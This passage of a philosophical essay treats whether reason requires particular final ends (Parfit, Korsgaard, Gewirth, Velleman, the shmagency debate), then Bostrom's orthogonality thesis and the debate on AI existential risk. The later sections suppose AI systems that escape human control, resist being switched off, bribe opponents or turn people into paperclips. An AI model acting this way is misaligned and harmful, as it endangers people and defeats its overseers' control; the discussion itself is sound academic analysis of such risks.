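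This protects the view that there are independent truths about what we call good. But if another community uses "gud" for whatever spreads its customs, its members may be right about what is gud, just as we are right about what is good. A realist about reasons also thinks there is a fact about which of the two, the good or the gud, anyone has reason to pursue. We can't conclude that there is such a fact just because both groups are right.

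### From agony to a list of ends

Even if realists can answer Street, their examples rule out few final ends. Parfit describes someone who wants to have sensations in the future that he will intensely dislike, though they won't make him feel less guilty or benefit him in any other way. If this desire is irrational in itself, instrumentalism is false. But we could accept that it is irrational to want suffering for its own sake, or to ignore future suffering because of the day of the week it will fall on, and still think that nearly all other ends are rationally permissible.

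The grass-counter isn't in agony, and he enjoys what he does. By Parfit's standards, his interest in lawns is more like wanting parsley on the moon than like being indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit also thinks it irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, which might apply to a man who counted without any pleasure or interest. But Parfit suspects that few actual desires are of this kind.

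The quickest way to reach a more demanding conclusion would be to extend the argument about agony to other people. If what agony is like gives us a reason to prevent it, and it makes no difference whether the agony comes on a Tuesday, it may also make no difference whose agony it is. The grass-counter would then have a reason to help the child that didn't depend on his desires. In 1984, however, Parfit thought that the distinction between oneself and others was different from the distinction between Tuesdays and other days. We are more directly related to our own feelings than to anyone else's, so it may not be irrational to care more about them. He deliberately left open whether reason requires everyone to care about morality and the needs of others.

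A full list of required ends might also include friendship, knowledge and the use of one's abilities. The examples about pain don't support any of these, and people disagree about them much more than they disagree about agony. A realist would have to defend each one separately, and Street could ask each time whether a coherent person who didn't care about it would be making a mistake. The grass-counter could rescue the child, schedule his operations for the least painful day, and spend the rest of his life counting grass without ignoring anything the examples show to matter.

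## Does being an agent commit one to particular ends?

The realists' examples do not rule out the grass-counter's choice to spend his life counting blades of grass. Kantians ask what he commits himself to by pursuing any end at all. Their approach is a form of constitutivism, the view that some norms or ends bind every agent because being an agent involves accepting them. If it worked, we could criticise his ends without relying on a desire that everyone happens to share, or on facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks.

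### Kant's test and Kant's end

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a man who needs money and thinks of borrowing it, though he knows he can't pay it back. The lender will want a promise. Kant would have the man examine his maxim, the principle he would be acting on, roughly as follows:

1. State the act together with its purpose: "When I need money, I will get a loan by promising to repay it, though I know I won't."
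2. Imagine a world in which everyone in need does this as a matter of course.
3. Ask whether you could will that world and still act on the maxim in it.

Suppose a man plans to get a loan by falsely promising to repay it. His plan fails Kant's universal law test because if everyone who needed money did the same, nobody would believe such promises. The plan works only because most people don't follow it. But the test rules out only one way of getting money. It doesn't show that he is wrong to want money, or what else he should want.

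Another of Kant's examples is closer to the case of the pond. A prosperous man would rather leave other people to their troubles. Kant concedes that a world in which everybody did so could exist, but he thinks the man couldn't will it, because he would sometimes need help himself. The grass-counter, too, could fall into the pond one day and need rescuing. Most people would find this argument persuasive, but someone might not if he cared so much about never interrupting his counting that he accepted the risk of drowning.

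Kant needs an end that everyone must respect, whatever else they want, and he finds it in humanity. Reath, in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, quotes Kant's description of humanity as the "capacity to set oneself any end at all". Treating this capacity as an end in itself means never using a person merely as a means, rather than producing as much of the capacity as possible. Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay it uses the lender merely as a means, since the lender can't agree to a plan that works only if he doesn't know about it.

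In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) reads Kant's argument that everyone must value this capacity as follows. When we choose something, we regard it as good. But it isn't good in itself, since we wouldn't find it good if it answered to none of our desires or interests. We take things to be important because they are important to us, so we must take ourselves to be important.

The last step looks like a mistake, since headaches make aspirin worth having without being worth having themselves. Korsgaard puts it better in a later essay, *Valuing Our Humanity*, where she explains that when we treat what is good for us as worth pursuing, we express the value we place on ourselves. Someone who thinks his own pleasure is worth an afternoon's trouble does seem to treat himself as a person whose pleasure matters. But a realist can still reject the earlier step and say that pleasure is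 worth having whether or not anyone values the person who feels it.

### From an impulse to a practical identity

Korsgaard's own theory starts with a difference between people and other animals. She says that an animal's attention is fixed on the world, and that the animal acts when it wants something. People can notice that they want something and ask whether wanting it is a reason to act. Once the grass-counter asks whether his urge to count is a reason to count, he can't answer the question just by noticing the urge again.

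An agent deciding whether to act on a desire needs a principle. If something outside his will imposed it, he wouldn't be choosing freely, so he has to adopt one himself. The only requirement so far is that he be able to treat the principle as a law, and Korsgaard calls this requirement the categorical imperative. Unlike Kant, she distinguishes it from the moral law, which tells us to act only on principles that all rational beings could act on together. The argument up to this point doesn't exclude a person who treats every passing desire as a reason, or an egoist who considers only the interests of her own life, because each has a law of a sort.

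In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard says more about why an agent needs principles. As Reath summarises the argument, by following principles you create a self over and above your various motives, and this self causes what you do. Suppose the grass-counter followed no principle, not even that of doing whatever he feels like. When his urge to count gave way to an urge to sleep, we could say that one force in him had overcome another, but not that he had decided anything. This is a plausible account of the difference between deciding and merely being moved by urges. But it gives him no reason to change his life, since a life devoted entirely to counting grass is more unified than most.

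People choose among principles using what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. This might be friend, parent or member of a religion. A psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because she couldn't tell them and still be the kind of doctor she values being. According to Korsgaard, obligations come from what our identities forbid, which is why people say they couldn't live with themselves if they did a certain thing. The grass-counter might think of himself as the man who knows the city's lawns and be ashamed of a careless count.

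Kong discusses G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has adopted the end of killing someone and so seems committed to taking the means. Korsgaard therefore has to find an identity that everyone shares and that could conflict with his identity as a Mafioso. Kong thinks she goes too far in her later work, where she traces instrumental and moral reasoning to the same source. If planning a murder already depends on the authority of moral reason, it is harder to explain how moral reason could override the plan and show it to be wrong.

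Korsgaard chooses our identity as human beings. She argues that people can't act without reasons, and can't have reasons without some view of who they are. The Mafioso could leave the Mafia and the grass-counter could lose interest in grass, but both would still need some practical identity. Korsgaard says that if they treat any identity as a source of reasons, they must also think it matters whether creatures like them live up to their identities, and so they must value their own humanity.

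She supports this with the example of communitarians, who say people should see themselves as members of particular communities. Someone who argues that human lives are meaningless without such ties is pleading on behalf of all human beings, and so already has an identity wider than membership in his community.

Unlike the communitarian, the grass-counter hasn't appealed to human needs. He can agree that he psychologically needs something to live for but deny that this is why lawns matter. He would probably give the grass itself as his reason. Even if Korsgaard is right, he gains a new source of reasons without losing the old one. She says that valuing humanity doesn't always override a person's other identities, and she gives no account of how to settle conflicts between them.

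### From my humanity to yours

So far the argument concerns only the value that the grass-counter places on himself. Korsgaard agrees with critics that consistency doesn't require him to value the drowning child's humanity as well, even though the child has the same capacity. Consistency can require him to admit that the child's humanity matters to the child just as his own matters to him, but he can admit this without caring about the child's humanity himself. Similarly, a chess player can admit that her opponent has the same kind of reason to win as she does without feeling any need to help.

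Korsgaard herself tries to close the gap by denying that reasons are private. She borrows an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein about someone who uses "S" to name a sensation that he could never, even in principle, describe to anybody else. If the only sign of S is that he feels like saying "S", he can't ever use the word wrongly, so it has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that reasons, like meanings, can't be private. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will now be ignoring them. When a student asks a teacher for a meeting and they settle on three o'clock tomorrow, they reason together and reach a single shared decision, rather than two private ones that happen to match.

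But as Korsgaard says, Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that nobody else could learn, not a personal language. The corresponding conclusion about reasons would be that nobody can have a reason that others couldn't understand. The two chess players understand each other's reasons but still don't share them. Similarly, the student and teacher might reason together because both want to meet.

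Korsgaard has another argument, adapted from Thomas Nagel. In it, you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it as well as dislike it, and to resent it is to think that the other person ought to stop. If you could put others under this obligation simply by being a person, then the stranger can put you under it too. Korsgaard thinks that animals can oblige us in a similar way, because their cries, like our words, are not mere noise.

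This argument works well against anyone who feels resentment, which is nearly everyone. But a tormentor who would hate being hurt without thinking that anybody owed him better treatment hasn't made the claim that the argument uses against him. Korsgaard replies that anyone who understands the stranger's question has already admitted that both of them are "someone". That seems true, but the tormentor could admit it and still deny that being someone gives a person a claim on others.

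### What an agent needs

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth tries to reach other people by a different route, which begins with what an agent needs. Each of us is supposed to go through the argument in the first person:

1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I can't achieve them without some freedom and well-being.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
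4. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to take them from me.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth says that no agent can deny the fourth step from his own standpoint without contradicting himself, not that a neutral observer would have to accept it. If the grass-counter claims a right against people who would drag him off his lawns, he has already said what others ought to do, so the last step is much easier than it was for Korsgaard. He can hardly refuse the same right to everyone else.

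The standard objection is to the move from "I must have" to "I have a right to". If two shipwrecked sailors must each have the same plank to survive, and it will hold only one, each can fight for it without thinking that the other ought to let go.

Gewirth answers that if an agent denies having the right, he must accept that others may take away his freedom and well-being, which contradicts his insistence that he must have them. But "others may take them" could mean either that they would violate no duty, which the sailor accepts, or that he is willing to let them, which he isn't. You can consistently think that your opponent does nothing wrong and do everything you can to stop him. Bernard Williams, who criticised Gewirth in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, thought that an agent could want others not to interfere without claiming that they ought not to.

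### Velleman's thinner aim

David Velleman assumes less about agents than Korsgaard or Gewirth does. In one of his examples, you are walking up Fifth Avenue when you realise that you don't know what you are doing there, and you stop until you remember. Velleman takes such cases to show that agents aim to understand what they are doing. On his view, they tend to do what would make sense to them, given what they know about themselves. Their reasons are the considerations that would make an action intelligible to them.

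This aim works in the background of a person's other ends and requires no moral end. The grass-counter understands himself very well when he kneels on a lawn, but he might be baffled to find himself wading into a pond.

Velleman thinks his theory supports morality indirectly. According to Clark, Velleman first explains how practical reason can be objective, and then how it supports morality. People find it easier to make sense of themselves when others can make sense of them too, and Velleman thinks this encourages communities to develop in a broadly moral direction. But this tendency doesn't make it irrational for a particular person to resist it.

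The aim may not exclude even very strange behaviour. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, reports Velleman's view that some people may understand themselves through stories and others through psychological causes, and that the nature of agency doesn't decide between them. Quinn's man who turns on radios has no story about why he does it. But if he knows about his disposition, he can cite it to explain his behaviour, so turning on the next radio makes sense to him in at least one way. Constitutivists face a general difficulty here, because if they require agents to aim at less, it is easier to believe that every agent has the aim, but the aim rules out fewer ends.

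### Can Caligula be coherent?

Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, tested Korsgaard's theory against a coherent Caligula, who makes others suffer on principle at every suitable opportunity and values himself as a master of cruelty. We can even suppose that he values his own capacity to set ends. Korsgaard therefore has to argue that his mistake is valuing this capacity in himself but not in other people.

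Caligula enjoys his victims' pleas precisely because he hears a person pleading, not mere noise. So he recognises other people in the way that Korsgaard thinks matters, and it makes him crueller. She considers someone who admits that being tormented would be terrible for him, but sees no reason in this to spare others, since he is, after all, himself. She says that the argument never really fails in this way, but it seems that it would fail with Caligula.

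A Kantian can object that Gibbard only stipulates that Caligula is coherent. We can also tell a story about a man who finds the largest prime number, even though that is impossible. The objection is fair, but we can prove that the prime number story involves a contradiction, and Korsgaard's argument about private reasons doesn't prove this about Caligula. Gewirth would say that Caligula must claim a right to his own freedom and well-being. Caligula could reply that he relies on his guards to protect them and doesn't need to claim a right. On Velleman's theory, Caligula may be making no mistake, since he knows exactly what he is doing and why.

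### Why be an agent?

Suppose a constitutivist did find an end that every agent must have, and that Caligula lacked it. David Enoch argued in 2006 that this wouldn't settle the matter, because Caligula could ask why he should care about being an agent. Enoch invented the "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that a given theory says agents must have. Ferrero quotes the shmagent's reply to Korsgaard: "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?"

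The objection relies on a comparison with games. The rules of chess govern how you move a knight, but they bind you only if you have a reason to play chess, and they don't supply that reason. If agency is similar, its rules bind only those who have a reason to be agents. That reason would have to come from somewhere else, so constitutivism couldn't explain all reasons.

Ferrero and Velleman reply that we can't step outside agency as we can step outside chess. Ferrero argues that people exercise agency in whatever else they do intentionally, including playing chess and giving it up. He also argues that when they ask whether they have reason to be agents, they are weighing reasons for action, which is what agents do. People can leave agency by falling asleep or dying, sometimes by choice, but a person deciding whether to go on living is still deliberating as an agent. A creature with no concern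 for reasons couldn't challenge anybody. Even if it made the sounds of the shmagent's speech, Ferrero says, it would be no more of a threat than a trained parrot.

Enoch suggested that someone who can't leave the game of agency might still play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. Ferrero answers that this makes sense for chess but not for agency. Someone forced at gunpoint to move the pieces correctly may only be pretending to play chess. But pretending is an intentional act, so anyone who pretends to be an agent is one.

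Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, answered that it doesn't matter whether anyone could occupy the shmagent's position. A philosopher might argue in a paper that writing papers rather than books is intellectually corrupting. She may be undermining herself, but if her argument is good, people who write papers have a problem. Similarly, we can ask whether the aims we can't help having are worth having, and showing that an imaginary opponent undermines herself doesn't answer that question.

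This seems right as far as it goes, since being unable to stop doing something is different from having a reason to do it. But the philosopher in the example has an argument against papers, while the shmagent has only asked for a reason. Ferrero accepts that agents can ask whether they should be agents, and that the answer might be no. They would then be in an odd position, because any step they took towards giving up agency would itself be an exercise of it.

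Others doubt that constitutivists need to supply a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. Parenthood may work like this, since people who had no particular reason to have a child still have reasons to feed the one they have. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from. It accepts that people can escape agency but denies that anyone outside it could ask whether there is a reason to be an agent. *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) replies that arguments about self-defeat do not address shmagents who already stand outside agency and are considering whether to enter.

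Whether there could be such shmagents depends on what we include in agency. Ferrero defends only a very general idea of agency, as the capacity to act for reasons and to ask for and give them. Nobody who lacked this capacity could consider anything. But someone could have it without caring about constituting himself in Korsgaard's sense. Ferrero would count him as an agent, and as a counterexample to Korsgaard's account of what agents aim at. So the agency we can't escape is only this general capacity, and Ferrero leaves it to others to show that any particular norms follow from it. Caligula asks for reasons, gives them and acts on them, so he can accept everything in Ferrero's reply.

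### Ends that reason leaves open

Most Kantians agree that reason requires very few ends. It doesn't require anyone to learn Italian, bake bread or walk a pilgrim route. Reath argues that reason can still help people adopt such ends, first when they judge whether an end is worth pursuing and then when they commit to it.

For the first stage, Reath develops Thomas Hill's idea about how to deliberate. Suppose Nadia is considering spending her evenings on the piano. She should be able to justify this choice to herself, now and later, and be satisfied on reflection with the kind of person it makes her. Reath thinks she should also give some weight to whether other people can see the point of it, though she may decide they are missing something. A Humean might recommend this procedure for finding out what she most wants, and a realist for finding out what is worth wanting. Reath thinks a good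 reason for an end just is a consideration that people would treat as a good reason when they deliberate in this way.

It is hard to see how this can be the whole explanation. Nadia should be satisfied with a life at the piano only if playing is worthwhile, yet on Reath's view it is worthwhile because she and others would be satisfied with it after proper reflection. Reath anticipates the charge that the procedure implicitly relies on independent values. He replies that features of the piano attract Nadia and seem to her to be reasons, and the procedure then determines which of them are reasons. This avoids relying on independent values at the start. But if two people follow the procedure carefully and remain satisfied with opposite verdicts, the theory gives no further way to say that one of them is wrong.

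Reath's account of commitment is easier to accept. Once Nadia has decided to learn the piano, she has a new reason to practise. Reath compares it to the reason created by a law requiring yearly car inspections. You may already have had good reasons to get your brakes checked, but the law adds a different kind of reason, one you can't set aside just because the garage is expensive. Nadia's commitment similarly rules out skipping practice merely because she feels bored tonight, though lasting boredom might be a reason to give up the piano.

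Reath denies that commitment adds anything to the merits of an end, so this view does not imply that Marta gave herself a reason to get up at four by deciding to own a thousand gloves. Commitment requires people to keep pursuing an end that they have judged worthwhile, and they can cancel the requirement by giving up the end. Marta went wrong before she committed to the end, because she never thought that the gloves were worth having.

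The grass-counter might do better under Reath's procedure. He can say that he enjoys counting, which others can understand even if they think he is wasting his talent for mathematics. If he has considered their opinion and expects to remain content, the procedure gives him no clear reason to stop. Reath also accepts that a criminal could pass, since other people can admire cunning, skill and courage. But he adds that ends aren't fully good unless they also meet moral standards. To apply those standards to someone like Caligula, a Kantian still has to show why valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing anyone else's.

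## What does the orthogonality thesis claim about intelligence and rationality?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines artificial intelligences with goals much like that of Rawls's grass-counter. One has the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another aims only to maximise the number of paperclips. The second, known as the paperclip maximiser, is much more alarming than the grass-counter, who leaves other people alone, because it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips.

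The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent and could rewrite itself wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* excludes all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals so complex that they cripple the agent, for instance because it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. Neither exclusion applies to counting sand or making paperclips.

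### What Bostrom means by intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to require more than this, and he illustrates the difference with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Parfit may be right that the man is irrational, but he could still be intelligent, since he can predict exactly how much a Tuesday operation will hurt, compare surgeons and book the best one. Bostrom takes no side on whether the man is irrational. He wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system could change the world a great deal even if it fell short of a philosopher's standard of rationality.

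The thesis is therefore compatible with realism about reasons. A realist can say that the paperclip maximiser would be extremely intelligent and still ignore overwhelming reasons.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't by itself make the orthogonality thesis true. Under that definition, a pointless goal doesn't count against an agent's intelligence, but an agent with that goal might still be unable to predict and plan well. For example, if nobody could learn to predict other people without coming to care about them, some combinations of skill and goal would be impossible.

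*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related objection, calling paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they separate intelligence from values completely. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may show that an intelligent organism must value something, and that organisms with different needs learn different things. But the paperclip maximiser also values something, and its goal would guide what it learned.

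Other writers define intelligence in the opposite way. Wright and Sparks (2023) argue in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* that a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however sophisticated it is. Melanie Mitchell argued similarly in a public debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. She said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple request would lack common sense that even humans have, so we shouldn't call its intelligence superhuman.

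Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, answers that if a system can enclose a star to capture its energy, refusing to call it intelligent doesn't make it any less powerful. That is a good reply to a purely verbal objection, but Wright and Sparks also make a practical proposal that researchers try to build machines that reason about which ends are good. Mitchell's machine might have misunderstood the request, which would be a failure of intelligence even in Bostrom's sense, or it might have understood what the speaker wanted and had a different goal.

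### Possible, no harder, or likely

People who discuss the orthogonality thesis sometimes confuse three claims: that an intelligent agent with a strange goal is possible, that the strangeness of the goal doesn't make the agent harder to create, and that such agents are likely. The first can be true even if the other two are false. For example, a few people have written novels without the letter "e", but this is harder than writing an ordinary novel, and the next novel you pick up almost certainly won't be like that.

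Bostrom's thesis is a claim about what is possible. Yudkowsky calls a version of it the weak form and adds a strong form, the claim that pursuing a goal intelligently is no harder than working out how to achieve it. He asks us to imagine aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we would remember to eat along the way. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as we would be for pay. Some goals would still be impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

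The strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and that blind spot made it worse at thinking about other things. It would also be false if a strange goal were especially hard to keep while the agent improved itself.

Yudkowsky's example shows that planning to make paperclips can serve an ordinary human desire for wealth. It is weaker evidence that a mind interested only in paperclips could acquire the same skill, since people learn much of what they know through curiosity and from one another. Yudkowsky replies that such a mind wouldn't need curiosity, because it would see that research leads to more paperclips. His reply seems right once the mind is clever enough to see which research will help, but it leaves open whether a mind could become that clever with no other interests.

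The third claim is about which goals the AI systems people build will probably have, and it doesn't follow from either of the others. Bostrom notes that his thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, whatever goal we liked. He also makes the additional claim that some goals are easier to combine with intelligence than others. For example, he says it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human values.

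In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship, so training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular goal. He treats the claim that it is hard to give AI systems the goals we want as a separate premise, and he isn't sure it is true. Even if every developer tried to build harmless systems and succeeded, so that all powerful AIs were harmless, the orthogonality thesis would still be true.

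### From idealised agents to ones we could build

Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis in three steps, starting with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that collects as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows that great intelligence can in theory be combined with an arbitrary goal. Armstrong then imagines a being with AIXI's resources that tries to design an efficient agent for our world with the same goal. Anyone who thinks such an agent couldn't exist has to say that this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail even with a million years and every incentive to succeed.

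Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary. But the designer can succeed only if there is a design to find, and the critic denies that there is one. Armstrong accepts that most of the claims on his list follow from this denial and only illustrate its strength. The claim that seems to add most is that even a sufficiently determined society would be unable to achieve the goal by its own efforts, which is very hard to believe when the goal is making paperclips.

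In the second step, Armstrong thinks that if we could build AI at roughly the human level, we could give it an extremely wide range of goals. Human beings have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and we could presumably copy any goal that a person has ever had. People also pursue a much greater variety of things as means than as ends. For example, someone threatened with a gun might spend all day putting sharks into tanks.

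Armstrong suggests building the threat into the machine. One part of it plans as well as a human and cares above all about its own survival. Another part, which can be quite simple, counts the paperclips and punishes the planner if there are too few. The machine as a whole would then pursue paperclips intelligently.

One could object that nothing in this machine wants paperclips for their own sake, since the planner only wants to survive. Under Armstrong's looser test, a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. The machine passes that test, which may be good enough for predicting what it will do. But a philosopher who doubts that a reflective mind could care only about paperclips has less reason to be persuaded, because the planner doesn't care about them.

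Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable at the third step, where he argues that it also holds for superhuman AI. The process that produced such an AI might push its goals in a particular direction. He describes two ways this could make the thesis false. Every superintelligence that humans designed might end up with one of a few goals, or there might just be large categories of goals that none of them could have.

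Armstrong's best argument against both uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that does nothing except answer questions accurately. Suppose it were connected to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The human-level AI could ask the Oracle what each action would lead to, and choose the one that produced the most paperclips. Together they would be a superintelligence with that goal. To avoid this conclusion, a critic has to say that nobody could build the Oracle, or that its accurate predictions would somehow be unusable for making paperclips. Armstrong adds that designers who knew their system's goals might drift would do everything they could to prevent it.

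This makes it hard to believe that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals. Armstrong admits that his arguments are weaker against the view that there are some goals no superintelligence could have, and that they don't prove the orthogonality thesis for agents we could build. He concludes that we can infer very little about an agent's final goals from its high intelligence.

### What if we say "rational" instead?

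If we reword the thesis to say that more or less any degree of rationality could go with more or less any final goal, philosophers will disagree about it much as they disagree about the grass-counter.

| View | The grass-counter | The paperclip maximiser | Is the reworded thesis true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalism | He can be irrational in how he counts, but not in wanting to count. | It can be irrational in how it makes paperclips, but not in wanting them. | Yes |
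| Williams's view | He has reason to do something else only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from his existing motivations. | It has no reason to spare people for their own sake if it cares only about paperclips. | Yes, for goals that would survive sound deliberation |
| Realism about reasons | He has reason to save the drowning child, but may otherwise be free to count. | It has overwhelming reason not to kill people for paperclips. | No, if being rational includes responding to such reasons |
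| Constitutivism | He may count within the limits that being an agent commits him to. | It violates those limits, or it isn't an agent. | No, if the limits protect other people |

For an instrumentalist, replacing "intelligent" with "rational" in the orthogonality thesis changes almost nothing, because being rational is nearly the same as being intelligent in Bostrom's sense. This may be why some people find the thesis too obvious to need an argument. A realist who takes "intelligent" to mean "rational" will think the thesis is plainly false.

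In principle, Williams's view applies to both characters in the same way, but the grass-counter may have more motivations than he realises. If he vividly imagined the child drowning, he might find that he cared. The paperclip maximiser has only one motivation, so imagining its victims would only give it information it could use to make paperclips. A real AI might have much more varied motivations, and on Williams's view it could then have reasons its designers never expected.

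Realists can say that the paperclip maximiser goes wrong by not caring about people. Those who, like Parfit in 1984, leave open whether reason requires us to care about others can say instead that so many paperclips are in no respect worth wanting. The grass-counter enjoys counting, but the maximiser need not enjoy anything, so it is more like Quinn's man with the radios. Realists who follow Broome in using "rational" only for coherence will accept the reworded thesis for any coherent goal.

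Constitutivists seem to face a more awkward problem, because if every agent values humanity and the maximiser doesn't, then apparently it isn't an agent. But Leffler (2019) defines constitutivism as appealing to features of agency that may be "actual or ideal". A constitutivist who appeals to ideal agency can say that the maximiser is a defective agent, as a leaking boat is a defective boat. Constitutivists need a similar account of human beings, because if violating the norms of agency meant not being an agent, no agent could deserve criticism for violating them.

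Even if a constitutivist denies that the maximiser is an agent, the maximiser would be less capable only if it lacked a feature that helps a system predict and plan. Some features that constitutivists discuss probably help, since a system that always followed its latest impulse couldn't carry out a ten-year plan. But the maximiser has more unity of purpose than most people, and it can compare two factories, decide which would produce more paperclips, and act on its decision. It lacks any respect for other people, but so does Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who can plan well.

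Gewirth's argument also fails here, though Armstrong reports that A. Kornai has used it as a starting point for thinking about the morality of AI. The maximiser could defend its power supply without claiming a right to it, like the shipwrecked sailors with their plank. To show that the maximiser would be less capable, a constitutivist would have to establish that planning well requires respecting others, and none of the arguments from agency does this.

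### Does the argument for existential risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

The orthogonality thesis matters outside philosophy mainly because of its place in an argument that AI might cause human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

1. There is a realistic prospect of superintelligent AI, and humans would not control it.
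2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, only more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

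Müller and Cannon then try reading both premises as claims about instrumental intelligence. AI systems already play the board game Go far better than any human, but they pose no threat, because they consider only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, such a system would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They compare the two kinds of system to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, and a general, who has to keep working out which battles matter.

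Müller and Cannon also consider the case where both premises are about general intelligence. They ask why a system that can think of bribing its opponent couldn't also realise that it is more honourable to win by playing well, or that some things matter more than Go. They find it arbitrary to assume that its thinking would stop just before it reached ethics. They accept that powerful instrumental systems could do great damage if people designed or used them badly, and they don't conclude that AI is safe.

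Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence, including reasoning about ethics, that wouldn't serve some goal. He also notes that when Müller and Cannon call a thought inaccessible to the AI, they might mean either that the AI can't consider whether the thought is true or that it can't conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider anything that we can, but greater intelligence often makes an agent less likely to accept a claim, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

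Häggström adds that for an AI that cares only about Go, "better" means something like "leads to more wins", so it would be right to reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. This is less convincing, because an AI that understood English would know that people don't use "better" this way. But Häggström doesn't need this point, because the AI could agree that keeping promises is better in our sense and still care only about Go. Dung defends the thesis this way in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, saying that a superintelligence might be the best of all at answering questions about what it ought to do without caring about the answers.

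Even if all intelligence is instrumental, as Häggström claims, reasoning might sometimes change an agent's goals as well as serve them. Eyesight similarly helps us get what we want but also shows us things that we then start to want.

Häggström recognises this possibility. He says that his defence would fail if there were an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it would compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical about it. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't see that something else was worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that fixed final goals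 of this kind are possible. Applied to people, the answer would also imply, strangely, that if the grass-counter came to care more about his lonely neighbour than about lawns, he had never really cared about counting for its own sake.

Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation fails because both premises can use "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning across nearly every domain. This sense is broad enough to cover bribes, off switches and moral philosophy. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that an agent with all this skill could have almost any final goal, not that the agent would be unable to think about its goals.

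Müller and Cannon read the thesis as if it did say this. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of their paper, they say that on their interpretation an agent couldn't consider whether a world with a lot of pleasure is better than one with a lot of pain. A critic replied that agents can consider whatever they like without being moved by it. Müller and Cannon also offer there a more formal version of the argument that AI is an existential risk. The first premise is that there is an existential risk if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals. The second is that there is such a prospect. This version is clearly valid, but they now say that the second premise is doubtful.

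Müller and Cannon object that a mind broad enough to escape our control would probably think about its goals and give up the bad ones. Bostrom's definition of intelligence doesn't answer this objection, because it only leaves aside the question of which ends are good. But their main evidence is that humans sometimes revise their goals after reflection, and humans who reflect also end up with very different goals, some of them terrible. Even if most superintelligences would give up a goal like making paperclips, the orthogonality thesis requires only that one could keep it.

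The orthogonality thesis contributes less to the argument about extinction than people often suppose. Häggström points out that a risk is any probability above zero that something will go wrong, and he estimates the risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10 per cent. The thesis can't support that figure or any other, because it is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which of them people are likely to build.

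## Could an AI recognise what it has most reason to do and remain unmoved?

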